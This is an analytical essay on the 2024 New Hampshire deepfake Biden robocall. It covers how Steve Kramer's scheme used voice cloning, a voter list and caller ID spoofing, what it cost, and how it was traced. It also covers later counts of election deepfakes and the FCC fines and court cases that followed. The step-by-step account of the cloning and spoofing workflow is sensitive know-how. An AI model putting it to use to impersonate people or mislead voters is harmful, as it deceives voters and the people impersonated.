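# How far the New Hampshire deepfake robocall holds as a precedent for AI governance

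## The January 2024 robocall: what was done, what it cost and what it is cited to show

On the evening of Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters in the state received a phone call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice, telling them to "save your vote for the November election". Biden had not recorded the message. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script, and an acquaintance had produced the audio by voice cloning, which uses AI and recordings of a person to generate speech that sounds like them. The result was a deepfake, which is audio, an image or video made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Kramer sent it out as a robocall, an automatically dialled phone call that plays a recorded or artificial voice.

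Senators, regulators and researchers have treated the case as a precedent ever since. Most people who cite it use the word loosely, to mean evidence from a past case about what AI misuse will look like and what will stop it, rather than in the legal sense of a ruling that binds later decisions. Such evidence is only as reliable as the facts behind it, and the facts here are unusually well documented. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone and broadcast services, obtained the emails, texts and payment records and laid them out in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024).

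### From the script to the confession

Biden had moved South Carolina to the front of the Democratic calendar and was not campaigning in the New Hampshire primary. His name was not on the ballot, but his allies were running a write-in campaign for him, as Fortune (2024) reported that week. Kramer had worked for a rival, Representative Dean Phillips, helping him get on the ballot in other states. Kramer has always said that he acted alone.

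On Friday 19 January, before he had the voice recording, Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting, a firm that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, to make around 25,000 calls on Sunday night. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed the script to Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans street magician who knew how to use AI tools. Carpenter used software from the speech company ElevenLabs and sent back two versions at 10:13. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150 over Venmo.

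That same Saturday Kramer sent Voice Broadcasting the audio and a list of likely Democratic primary voters. The calls were to start at 6:15 on Sunday evening and play to both live listeners and answering machines. On Sunday he supplied a phone number for the calls to display in place of the caller's own, a practice known as caller ID spoofing. Ramer and Swenson (2024), in *Fake AI-generated Biden robocalls orchestrator faces $6m fine and criminal charges*, identified the number's owner as Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run the write-in campaign. Kramer had found the number in a public campaign-finance filing. He told investigators he wanted a local number because people in New Hampshire are more likely to answer one. By 7:12 that evening Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 calls.

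The false number exposed the scheme almost immediately. At about 6:17, two minutes after the scheduled start, a man called Sullivan about a political call he had just received, apparently from her phone. She shrugged it off. By eight o'clock, while out at dinner, she had received calls from ten more unfamiliar numbers. She called one back and reached a woman who said she had received a call from President Biden and wanted to be taken off the list. With Kramer's permission, Voice Broadcasting had added a closing line telling people to call Sullivan's number to be removed. The woman seems to have believed the voice was Biden's.

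Reporters phoned David Scanlan, New Hampshire's secretary of state, about the call the same night, he recalled at a hearing in April 2024 (transcript in Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of AI*, 2025). On Monday morning Sullivan reported the robocall to the state attorney general's office. The New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) told voters that day to disregard the message entirely, so the correction was out before the polls opened.

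Finding the caller took longer. Investigators used traceback, which follows a call back through the phone companies that carried it to find who placed it. The trail led from Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put many of the calls onto the public network, to a Texas company called Life Corporation, then to Voice Broadcasting, which shares owners with Life, and finally to Kramer. The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024) named Life on 6 February, sixteen days after the calls. The FCC bases the link to Kramer on a subpoena response from Life dated 7 February, so investigators probably had his name by then. The public learned it on 23 February, when Carpenter took his story to NBC News. Kramer, who had assured Carpenter by phone that nobody could trace a spoofed call, admitted responsibility three days later.

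The number of calls remains unsettled. The figure of 9,581 comes from Life's response to the FCC. Nomorobo, a call-monitoring service, gave an early estimate of 5,000 to 25,000. A footnote in the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) records a late disclosure by Lingo that it alone had handled 13,235 calls showing Sullivan's number. The FCC had no time to check Lingo's figure before publishing the notice, and it still used 9,581 in its final order four months later.

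### What the money bought

Carpenter's $150 for the imitation of the president's voice works out to about 1.6 cents for each of the 9,581 calls. Most of that was his fee. The Washington Examiner's *New Orleans magician claims rival Democratic campaign asked him to make fake* reports that he told NBC News the audio took him less than 20 minutes to make and cost $1.

Kramer estimated in an interview that he spent about $500 on the whole operation and got $5 million worth of media coverage (Ramer, 2024, *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden*). If the $500 includes Carpenter's fee, the scheme cost roughly five cents a call and the voice accounted for less than a third of the total. Nobody has published Voice Broadcasting's invoice, so the total rests on Kramer's word, and he had reason to understate it.

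Everything except the voice came from the ordinary robocall trade. Kramer had a voter list, as any consultant in his line of work would, and a commercial firm did the dialling. Displaying Sullivan's number cost nothing. American carriers must rate internet-based calls to tell other carriers how sure they are that the caller may use the number displayed. Lingo gave its top rating to all 3,978 calls that the FCC attributed to it, based only on a one-page form that Life had completed in 2021. This made carriers further along less likely to block the calls or flag them as suspicious. Lingo, which let the calls through for reasons unrelated to AI, could be called a point of control, meaning a company or service that misuse must pass through and that a regulator can order to stop it.

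An earlier robocall campaign was larger and used no cloned voice. In August 2020, according to a legal complaint by the State of New York (2022), the political operatives Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman hired a calling firm to send a message to more than 85,000 numbers, about nine times Kramer's total. The speaker, introduced as "Tamika Taylor" of a civil rights group, falsely warned that police, debt collectors and vaccine enforcers would obtain the personal details of anyone who voted by mail.

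### Would an impressionist have done as well?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI made very little difference. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they point out that Kramer played everyone the same recording, and that a hired voice impersonator could have made it about as easily, as a cheap fake (deceptive media made without AI). They estimate that making any of the deceptive items they examined without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. Scanlan (2024), in *Testimony of David Scanlan, New Hampshire Secretary of State*, also thought a live impersonator could have accomplished the same thing.

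On price this looks right. Kramer did hire a person, and $150 is not obviously less than an impressionist would have charged.

But the fee does not show what AI changed. Carpenter is a magician, and he did not need to be able to imitate Biden's voice. Kramer needed a convincing imitation on a Saturday morning, with the calls booked for the next evening, and voice cloning meant that almost anybody with a laptop could make one. Kramer could have made the clip himself for a dollar, in which case there would have been no magician to go to NBC (though the phone records would still have led to Kramer). Cloning also made a plausible cover story available. In Vermont Public's *Magician says political consultant hired him to create AI robocall* (2024), Carpenter says that he thought Kramer worked for the Biden campaign, and that the job was pitched to him as a way to spare the candidate a trip to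 a recording studio. AI therefore reduces the skill, the time and the number of willing people that a fake requires. Scanlan, who called the robocall "kind of primitive", was likewise troubled by how easily someone with little experience of AI had made it.

This does not matter much for one recording played to ten thousand people, because making the recording was never the hard part. It would matter far more if every call were different, since nobody can hire an impressionist for each voter. Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake-detection company Reality Defender, told the same Senate Judiciary Committee hearing to expect live fakes aimed at one person at a time, in the voice of a spouse or a boss. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument depends on the word "static", so it is sound for New Hampshire but does not settle the case Colman describes.

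They also doubt that many people would believe the president was personally phoning to ask them not to vote. But a listener only had to believe that Biden had recorded the message. Campaigns send out recorded messages constantly, and this one ended with opt-out instructions like any other.

### Voice cloning since the call

Witnesses at the April 2024 Senate hearing already described voice cloning as a commodity. Zohaib Ahmed, whose company Resemble AI sells synthetic voices, said the models need only minutes or even seconds of someone's speech. He then played the senators four clips and asked them to guess which one was real. Senator Amy Klobuchar, who had just heard the New Hampshire recording for the first time, found it impossible to tell that it was not Biden, while Colman rated it a medium-level fake. Everyone in the room knew the recording was fake before it played, so these impressions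 are weak evidence of whether a voter at home would have recognized it as fake.

The evidence on safeguards is firmer. In 2025 Consumer Reports told the Senate that it had tested six online services offering free or cheap voice cloning. Many of them skipped even basic precautions, such as making the user read out a consent script or collecting identifying information from customers.

Either precaution would have mattered in New Hampshire. Biden would not have read a consent script for Carpenter, and an identified customer account would have given investigators a trail that did not depend on phone records. Some companies do run such checks; Ahmed said that Resemble obtains consent from every speaker. But Colman told the senators that people who mean harm will pick a tool that does not follow the rules. One company's precautions therefore mostly send such people to a less careful company, and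 some companies were still careless in 2025.

### Did anyone stay home?

Nobody knows whether the call kept anyone from voting. Scanlan said in his written testimony that this was hard to know, and added that turnout was a record for a Democratic primary with an incumbent president seeking a second term. He first told the senators that the call "did not seem to have an impact on that election", but when the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, pressed him, he said "we truly don't know what the impact was".

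Later accounts tend to omit the retreat. The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven’t Destroyed Democracy—Yet* (2024), for instance, cites testimony from New Hampshire for the claim that the call "had no discernible impact on turnout". Kramer makes a similar argument, noting that Biden won comfortably as a write-in. The wide margin shows that the call did not change the winner, but it does not show whether the call kept anyone at home.

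High turnout cannot answer that question either, because no one observed what turnout would have been without the calls. If the calls had kept one recipient in fifty at home, about 190 people would not have voted, far too few to detect in a statewide total that also reflected an organised write-in drive and heavy press attention. Past primaries with an incumbent are a poor comparison because the incumbent was not on the ballot in this one. The calls could even have raised turnout. Kramer told investigators that people offended by the call were probably more motivated to vote, and the official warnings may have reminded others of the election. Comparing the people on Kramer's list with similar voters he did not call might reduce the uncertainty, but Scanlan cited no such comparison.

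### What people take the case to show

Kramer says the calls were a warning. He told Ramer that he had grown frustrated with the slow pace of AI regulation, made a New Year's resolution to do something about it, and chose the Sunday before the primary because the whole country would be watching. Some of the record fits this account. He told investigators that he picked Sullivan partly for her media contacts and expected her to "blow it up". Someone trying to suppress votes quietly would be unlikely to want that publicity.

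Other parts of Kramer's conduct fit badly with his stated motive. On the Monday he sent Carpenter a link to a news story with the message "shhhhhhh", and according to Carpenter he also asked for their emails to be deleted. He said nothing in public until Carpenter had exposed him. Kramer says he meant to wait until after the South Carolina primary. The FCC did not believe him and concluded that he intended to deceive people out of voting. His motive affects how far the case generalises, because a stunt designed to make people fear a wave of deepfakes is weak evidence that one was coming.

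Many people drew that conclusion anyway. Blumenthal opened the April hearing by saying that "a deluge of deception, disinformation, and deepfakes" was about to descend on the public, and New Hampshire was his leading example. In *Statement of Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel*, Rosenworcel (2024), as head of the FCC, grouped the call with manipulated clips from elections in Nigeria and Slovakia, presenting it as the American example of something already happening abroad.

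The least disputed reading is that voice cloning is cheap. Starks (2024) wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks* that all it took was an acquaintance, publicly available software and $150. He thought the call might have had less impact if Kramer had not been able to copy Biden's voice so easily, but acknowledged in a footnote that illegal robocalls had been used to suppress votes before. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI is cheap but reply that the alternatives are too.

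They are also the clearest source for the view that existing law can cope. They write that rules against such robocalls have existed for years, and point to the $6 million fine that the FCC imposed on Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act, a 2009 law that forbids caller ID spoofing done to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. Rosenworcel's position is more mixed. She was proud of the FCC's ruling, issued within three weeks of the calls, that cloned voices fall under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), which restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. "We will find you and you will pay," she wrote when the commission finalised the fine. But in the same statement she argued for new rules requiring callers and political advertisers to disclose their use of AI, which suggests she did not think the old ones were sufficient.

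In the most ambitious reading, the robocall, which cost about $500, is a lesson about AI in general and a reason to license the technology. If a street magician can cause this much trouble, Blumenthal said, imagine what Vladimir Putin or China could do. He then asked the witnesses to endorse a framework he and Senator Josh Hawley had proposed, under which an independent body would license AI models before deployment and test them for safety, much as the Food and Drug Administration reviews drugs. Kapoor and Narayanan drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the call, arguing that political misinformation is not fundamentally a technological problem and that curbing AI will not fix it.

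## Whether the feared wave of election deepfakes arrived

In January 2024, the month of the robocall, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world and said AI was amplifying the problem. Kapoor and Narayanan quote this forecast at the start of their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute and argue against it. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a review of the evidence on AI and elections, cites other forecasts, including a 2023 prediction of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". It also cites a large survey of AI researchers in which 86% were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

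Talk of a "wave" combines four predictions: that there would be many deepfakes, that many of them would be deceptive, that the deception would change votes, and that voters would stop trusting what they see and hear. Some of these can prove right while others prove wrong. For example, a country could have many AI-made campaign videos that fool nobody, or a single convincing fake could do damage in a year with hardly any others.

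### The 2024 counts

Kapoor and Narayanan analyzed WIRED magazine's database of known uses of AI to make political content in the 2024 elections worldwide. For each of the 78 entries, they judged whether the maker had meant to deceive. They counted a fake clip of a candidate saying something they never said as deceptive, but not parody, a chatbot's honest mistake or a candidate's openly translated speech. They found no deceptive intent in 39 cases. Four of the other 39 were financial scams that used fake videos of politicians, which leaves 35 deceptive political items.

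Much of the rest was ordinary campaigning. A Californian candidate with laryngitis typed messages and had a clone of his own voice read them to voters. In Indonesia, according to Michigan Public (2024), the party Golkar used AI to show the former dictator Suharto endorsing its candidates. Suharto had died in 2008, so few Indonesians can have thought he recorded the endorsement himself.

Intent is a judgement call, and Kapoor and Narayanan were testing their own prediction, since they had argued in earlier essays that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse. But other tallies also suggest that AI played a minor part. The News Literacy Project, which documented known misinformation about the 2024 US election, found cheap fakes about seven times as often as AI-generated content. In one, someone slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris to make her sound as if she were slurring her words.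 Kapoor and Narayanan report that cheap fakes outnumbered deepfakes in Bangladesh by more than 20 to one. These ratios are based on the number of items, not how many people saw them, so a single widely shared deepfake could have reached more people than many cheap fakes combined.

The largest count indicates that AI use in the 2024 elections was widespread but infrequent. Trauthig and colleagues compiled 215 incidents for *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), published by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a research body. The study covered all 50 countries that held competitive national elections that year, and according to its abstract, four-fifths of them had at least one incident. IPIE presents this as evidence of widespread adoption, but the total averages about four incidents per country over a whole election year, under a definition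 broad enough to include voter targeting.

### Cases that never reach a database

These counts depend heavily on journalists. IPIE built its database from an analysis of global media, according to its press release (IPIE, 2025). DGAP's *AI/Democracy Initiative*, a similar project at a German foreign-policy institute, defends the method by saying that the incidents the media cover are "arguably the most impactful". This is reasonable for public videos, because they have to spread to have an effect, and reporters notice things that spread.

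Deepfake phone calls are hard to expose because each call reaches one listener and usually leaves only an entry in a phone company's records. The New Hampshire robocall came to light within minutes because Kramer had made it appear to come from Kathy Sullivan's number. If he had displayed a disconnected number and called only 300 people, he might have escaped notice altogether.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the small total could mean the database is missing many entries, but they note that other databases are of similar size, such as the German Marshall Fund's list of 133 deepfakes. These databases probably draw on much the same news coverage, though, so their similar sizes are only weak evidence that the coverage missed little. The counts are best read as minimums, probably close to the true number of public fakes but possibly far below the number of private ones.

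Still, a large campaign of cloned-voice calls would have been hard to hide, since some recipients would have complained. In December 2024, PolitiFact observed that the New Hampshire call stood out partly because nobody had repeated it.

### Why deception was rarer than expected

Kapoor and Narayanan offer two explanations. The first is that AI makes a false clip cheaper to produce but no cheaper to distribute, and distribution was always the harder part. The second is that people look for information that fits what they already believe, so misinformation mostly reaches partisans who agree with it and need little convincing. A crude edit is good enough for them, and a flawless one will not win over the other side, so additional fakes compete for the same audience. Kapoor and Narayanan add that this applies best to polarised, close races in which the main parties are equally good at reaching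 voters.

Simon and Altay put more weight on how hard it is to persuade anyone. They cite Kalla and Broockman's meta-analysis of 40 field experiments, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. The average effect in nine further experiments by the same researchers was also zero. Another team removed political ads from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and detected no change in turnout or in how much people liked the candidates. An eight-month online campaign aimed at two million persuadable voters affected turnout only slightly.

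All of this explains why deepfakes would achieve little, but it explains less well why so few people tried them. Campaigns do not abandon methods merely because experiments show they hardly work, and Simon and Altay report that more than $15 billion went into the 2024 US election cycle. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), an interview study, offers a more direct reason. It found that people who make AI propaganda often make the use of AI obvious to limit their legal and reputational risks. A consultant caught faking a rival's confession could lose clients or end up in court, while one who turns the rival into a cartoon risks very little.

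Precautions may also have helped. PolitiFact counted 16 states that passed laws on AI in elections, and officials published guidance on spotting fakes. But if these measures had been the main cause, we would expect many more deceptive cases in countries that took fewer of them, and worldwide counts do not show that.

These explanations fit the New Hampshire robocall rather badly. Distribution was easy for Kramer, who had a voter list and a firm ready to dial it for a few cents a call. He also did not depend on demand for his message, because he was calling likely Democratic voters, in the voice of the president many of them supported, to talk them out of voting when they may well have planned to. The persuasion experiments test whether arguments can make people prefer a candidate, whereas the robocall gave people who already had a preference a false reason to stay at home. Fear of being identified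 restrains only those who expect to be identified, and Kramer had told Carpenter that nobody could trace a spoofed call.

Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a deepfake video made to look like a news bulletin showed one of the candidates, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. Like the robocall, it targeted people's reason to vote rather than their opinions. A supporter of Connolly who believed it would have seen no point in turning out. Connolly won by a wide margin, so the video did not change the result, but as with Biden's write-in victory, the win is little evidence of whether anyone stayed at home. The case does show that someone other than Kramer thought the method worth trying.

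### The 2026 midterms

Two years later, AI was common in American campaigns. The Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists who track election advertising, published its first count of ads made or enhanced with AI in May, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), and updated it in September, in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026), in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, reported the project's October figures. The last figure in the table below comes from a Poynter report summarised in Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

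| Date of count (2026) | Source | AI ads found | Spending | From Republican or conservative sponsors | No AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Wesleyan Media Project | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 52% |
| 4 September | Wesleyan Media Project | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 69% |
| Mid-October | Greenwood | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 73% |
| 12 November | Deck | – | $187 million | 90% | – |

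The project had identified less than $50,000 of such spending for the whole 2024 cycle, so the November total is more than 3,000 times the earlier one. The 2024 figure is a weak basis for comparison, because the project called its AI tracking "a new line of analysis" in May 2026 and probably nobody had searched the 2024 ads as thoroughly. The rise within 2026 also partly reflects a more thorough search, since the project's own coders had only just started work when the May count came out.

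The same goes for the falling share of ads with a disclaimer. The project found some AI ads by searching for disclaimers, a method that finds labelled ads first. As coders began to flag unlabelled ads by eye, the labelled share was bound to drop, even if sponsors were labelling their ads as often as before.

Even so, method does not explain most of the growth. Twenty of the 33 ads in the May count had first aired since the beginning of April. Greenwood also cites a survey of political consultants in which 83% used AI tools for work at least weekly, up from 59% a year earlier. The project says its totals are undercounts because it catches obvious fakes but misses subtler uses.

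The dollar figures are estimates by the tracking firm AdImpact of what sponsors spent on each ad, so they mainly reflect the cost of getting ads in front of people. The October total averages more than $600,000 an ad, while Kramer spent about $500 in all, by his own account. The $137 million therefore fits Kapoor and Narayanan's point about distribution fairly well. Production has become cheap, but campaigns still pay heavily for an audience. In late May, AI ads accounted for only roughly 1% of the nearly $2 billion that had gone into congressional and gubernatorial races.

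Some of these ads are also not deepfakes in the sense people feared, because voters don't need a label to tell that they are fake. In *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising*, Amos (2026) describes ads showing Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, as Batman, and Steve Hilton, who ran for governor of California, as a gladiator before a cheering crowd.

Others are harder to dismiss. A Republican super PAC ran an ad in Ohio showing a lifelike Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate, as a birthday party guest who won't leave. *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?* (Shuham, 2026) describes him stabbing at a half-finished sheet cake. Viewers presumably took this as a joke about a politician who keeps running. But a group called Citizens for Sanity posted videos in which James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee in Texas, appears to proclaim that "Jesus Christ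 was a radical feminist". According to PolitiFact, the figure is lifelike and the events never happened. Someone scrolling past could easily think Talarico had said it on camera. His opponent, Ken Paxton, later ran a realistic fake of him too, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026).

So the restraint that *Generative Propaganda* describes had weakened by 2026, at least among American campaigns. They were willing to show voters invented scenes without a label. In a poll by a consultants' foundation that year, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to fake a video of an opponent saying something they never said. Legal risk was low in many places, since there is no federal rule and state disclosure laws are a patchwork, as Franz and Ridout (2026) note in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*. Nobody has published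 a breakdown of the 220 ads like the one Kapoor and Narayanan made for 2024, so the share meant to deceive is unknown.

### Did the ads change votes?

There is little evidence about the impact of political ads made with AI. In late October, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that their electoral and social impact was yet to be seen, and Amos still posed it as a question after the vote. Political strategists and experts had told Reuters in March that the ads appeared to be effective, in a story carried by The Express Tribune (2026), but strategists sell advertising and so have an incentive to say it works.

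Research on audiences points in both directions. Greenwood (2026), in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds*, reports that consumers were more likely to prefer ads made by people, but a voter can dislike an ad and still absorb its message. A Utah Valley University study, covered in KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*, found that viewers rated deepfakes as at least as credible as real videos and that the fakes swayed opinion just as well. This is good evidence that people can be fooled, but it shows less about elections than the headline suggests. If genuine campaign ads persuade almost nobody in a general election, equally persuasive fakes will also have little effect.

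The best candidate for a counterexample comes from a primary. Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky lost his Republican primary in May 2026 after opponents had run an AI-generated ad against him. According to The Fulcrum, he later said on *Meet the Press* that the ad was "actually very effective on the boomers". The average of zero that Simon and Altay cite does not cover this case, because it comes from general elections, where party loyalty settles most people's choice in advance. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so an ad can make more of a difference.

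Massie's remark is still weak evidence. His opponent had Donald Trump's endorsement, and the Wesleyan Media Project puts total spending in the race at $33 million, almost $10 million of it in the final week. Either could explain his loss, and a defeated candidate has an obvious reason to blame a trick. The defeats of candidates who used AI, such as Hilton, are equally weak evidence that AI ads don't work. Isolating the effect would require showing an AI ad in some randomly chosen areas and a conventional ad with the same message in others.

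### Trust

The prediction about trust is the hardest to test, and people tend to fall back on it when the evidence on votes does not support their fears. One of Michigan Public's interviewees thought the whole information environment had become polluted in 2024, and that some people had stopped trying to sort true from false. Nate Persily of Stanford similarly told Axios in September 2026 that the more artificial media people consume, the less able they will be to tell true from false, and the less they may care. Kapoor and Narayanan, though sceptical, accept one version of the worry, known as the liar's dividend. Once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine and embarrassing recording as AI.

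It is plausible, but Persily presents AI as worsening an existing decline in trust, and nobody has measured AI's share of it. Simon and Altay also raise the possibility that alarm about AI in elections could itself lower people's trust in democracy. A survey they cite found that 84% of people across eight countries were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. Some of that concern must come from coverage of deepfakes, since so few people had encountered a deceptive one. The New Hampshire call reached about ten thousand phones, and far more people heard about it on the news.

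### Signed ads and anonymous calls

The surge of 2026 differs from the robocall in having identifiable sponsors. Citizens for Sanity posted its fake videos of Talarico openly, so his campaign and the press could see them and answer. PolitiFact could also send questions to the group, although the group did not reply. Kramer, by contrast, concealed his role by using someone else's phone number. A known sponsor can still mislead people, but having to face the response probably discourages the crudest lies, such as a false voting date or a fake withdrawal, which would be indefensible once exposed.

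Kapoor and Narayanan did not think better technology would eventually make AI disinformation more effective, and nothing from 2026 clearly refutes them. But the small number of deepfakes in 2024 was a poor guide to how many would follow. That number depended on how good the tools were and how many consultants had learned to use them. Both changed quickly, and within two years there were many deepfakes.

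Those who treated New Hampshire as the first sign of a wave were eventually right about the quantity, but they expected cheap anonymous fraud rather than the expensive advertising that came from parties and their allies. The 2026 figures don't show whether anonymous fraud also grew, because the Wesleyan Media Project looked at broadcast television, streaming and online ads but did not count phone calls.

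## What regulators and courts did under existing law

Federal and state officials dealt with Kramer's robocall under rules written before voice cloning was a concern, and they started within about two weeks. The dates below come from the FCC's final order against Kramer, except those in the last two rows, which come from Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026).

| Days after the calls | Date | Step |
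|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 February 2024 | Federal and state officials send cease-and-desist letters to Lingo and Life |
| 18 | 8 February 2024 | The FCC rules that the TCPA covers AI-generated voices |
| 123 | 23 May 2024 | The FCC proposes a $6 million fine for Kramer |
| 213 | 21 August 2024 | Lingo settles with the FCC for $1 million |
| 249 | 26 September 2024 | The FCC makes Kramer's fine final |
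| 509 | 13 June 2025 | A jury acquits Kramer on all 22 state charges |
| 669 | 20 November 2025 | A federal court enters a default judgment against Kramer |

The steps taken quickly dealt with phone companies and future calls, but those against Kramer himself took much longer. There is no public sign that he has paid any of the money.

### Pressure on the phone companies

In its letter of 6 February, the FCC told Lingo to stop putting illegal robocalls onto the network. It also notified every other American voice provider that they could refuse all of Lingo's calls without legal liability if Lingo did not deal with the problem within 48 hours. If other carriers had done so, Lingo could not have completed most of its customers' calls. On the same day, the New Hampshire Department of Justice ordered Life to stop violating state election law, and a task force of 51 attorneys general demanded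 that Life stop transmitting suspected illegal robocalls.

All of this came two weeks after the primary, too late for the voters Kramer had called, and the letters could only make similar calls harder in the future.

The settlement with Lingo had the same purpose. The FCC had proposed a $2 million penalty for breaches of its caller ID authentication rules, and Lingo agreed to pay $1 million. It also promised to check more carefully who its customers are and who sends it calls, and to follow the authentication rules strictly. These duties are unrelated to AI. If Lingo meets them, it will no longer give a caller its top rating on the basis of a one-page form from 2021.

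### What the AI ruling added

On 8 February the FCC unanimously declared that the TCPA's phrase "artificial or prerecorded voice" includes AI-generated voices. It could act quickly because it was interpreting an existing statute and had already opened the relevant proceeding in 2023.

The ruling changed very little for Kramer's call. Carpenter's clip was a recording, so it was "prerecorded" whether Biden, an impressionist or software had produced it. The ruling matters more for AI that composes its side of a conversation during the call, because nothing is prerecorded and a caller might otherwise have argued that the law did not apply. Rosenworcel also valued the ruling as a basis for state attorneys general to sue callers and seek damages.

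The ruling makes cloned voices subject to the TCPA's consent rules rather than banning them. Those rules are stricter for cellphones than for landlines. To call a cellphone, the caller needs the recipient's prior express consent, except in an emergency or where the FCC has granted an exemption. As The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) explains, the FCC has exempted noncommercial calls to residential landlines since 1992, on condition that the caller makes no more than three calls to a line in any 30 days, offers an automated opt-out and keeps a do-not-call list.

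A campaign can therefore still use an AI voice in calls to landlines without prior consent, and in calls to the cellphones of people who have agreed to it. FCC rules also require a recorded message to identify the caller, but Kramer's did not.

### The $6 million fine

The FCC fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act. It had to show that he knowingly caused phones to display a misleading number, with one of the wrongful aims the act lists. It found that he meant to defraud voters of their chance to vote, and to harm Sullivan by sending her a stream of confused callers. Because the act requires wrongful intent but not actual harm, the FCC did not need to show that anyone had believed the message or stayed home.

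To set the fine, FCC staff verified that a sample of 3,000 of the 9,581 calls showed a false number. The FCC charged $1,000 per call, its usual starting figure in mass-spoofing cases, and doubled the total because the conduct was deliberate, harmful and egregious. The legal maximum was $14,067 per violation, or about $42 million for the 3,000 calls.

A spoofing violation does not depend on what the caller says, so Kramer would have been equally liable if he had hired a human impersonator. If he had played the same clip while displaying his own number, the spoofing law would not have applied. AI may have affected the size of the fine, since the FCC listed his misuse of it among the reasons for a higher penalty, but the other reasons could probably have justified doubling the fine by themselves.

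The 2020 robocalls by Wohl and Burkman are a useful comparison because they used no cloned voice. The two men faced criminal charges and a fine of about $5.1 million, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). That fine was under the TCPA, so the FCC had two ways to punish a deceptive political robocall before anyone cloned Biden's voice.

### Can the FCC make him pay?

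One commissioner, Nathan Simington, dissented from the fine without publishing a statement, almost certainly for procedural reasons. In June 2024 the Supreme Court had ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud through in-house proceedings, because defendants had a right to a jury. Broadband Breakfast's *Supreme Court's Jarkesy Ruling Popping up in FCC Enforcement Actions* (2024) reports that Simington then promised to oppose every FCC fine until the agency determined how the decision affected its powers. His fellow Republican Brendan Carr had taken a similar position, according to Communications Daily's *Simington Vows Dissent From All Cash Forfeitures Post-Jarkesy in Kidvid Fine Opposition* (2024), but did not dissent in Kramer's case.

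The Supreme Court settled the question in June 2026, when it ruled on challenges by AT&T and Verizon to their own fines. It upheld the FCC's procedure by eight votes to one, but on grounds that leave the fines with little force. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026) reports that the Court treated an FCC fine as a statement of the agency's views, which does not resolve the dispute. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) explains that a person who receives such a fine does not have to pay until the government has sued and won at a fresh jury trial.

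This makes the $6 million fine look much less impressive. The FCC ordered Kramer to pay within 30 days and warned that it might refer the debt to the US Department of Justice if he did not. He never gave a substantive response to the proposed fine, and under the 2026 decision he can keep ignoring the final one unless the department takes him to court. There is no public sign that it has. Rosenworcel promised to find such callers and make them pay, and so far the FCC has found Kramer but has not made him pay.

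### The criminal trial

New Hampshire charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. According to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, he again told the jury in Laconia that the calls were a warning. The defence also argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it, and that Biden was not a candidate in it. The jury acquitted him on every count.

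Juries do not give reasons, so nobody outside the jury room knows which argument worked. If the jurors accepted the argument about the straw poll, the acquittal has almost no bearing on other elections. No defendant could have claimed that the November 2024 election was unofficial or that its candidates were not really candidates. The argument that the call was meant as a warning is more worrying, because anyone who fakes a politician's voice can say afterwards that he was trying to raise awareness. The FCC rejected this explanation, but it did not have to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt.

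The verdict is still the best available evidence of how well a general law against deceiving voters works against a deepfake. The prosecution lost even though it had the defendant's emails and payment records, and he admitted what he had done, denying only that it was a crime.

### The voters' lawsuit

The League of Women Voters, its New Hampshire branch and three voters who received the call sued Kramer and the three companies that carried it. All three companies settled. The plaintiffs dropped their claims against Lingo in March 2025, and the other two, Life and Voice Broadcasting, then accepted a judgment that the court approved.

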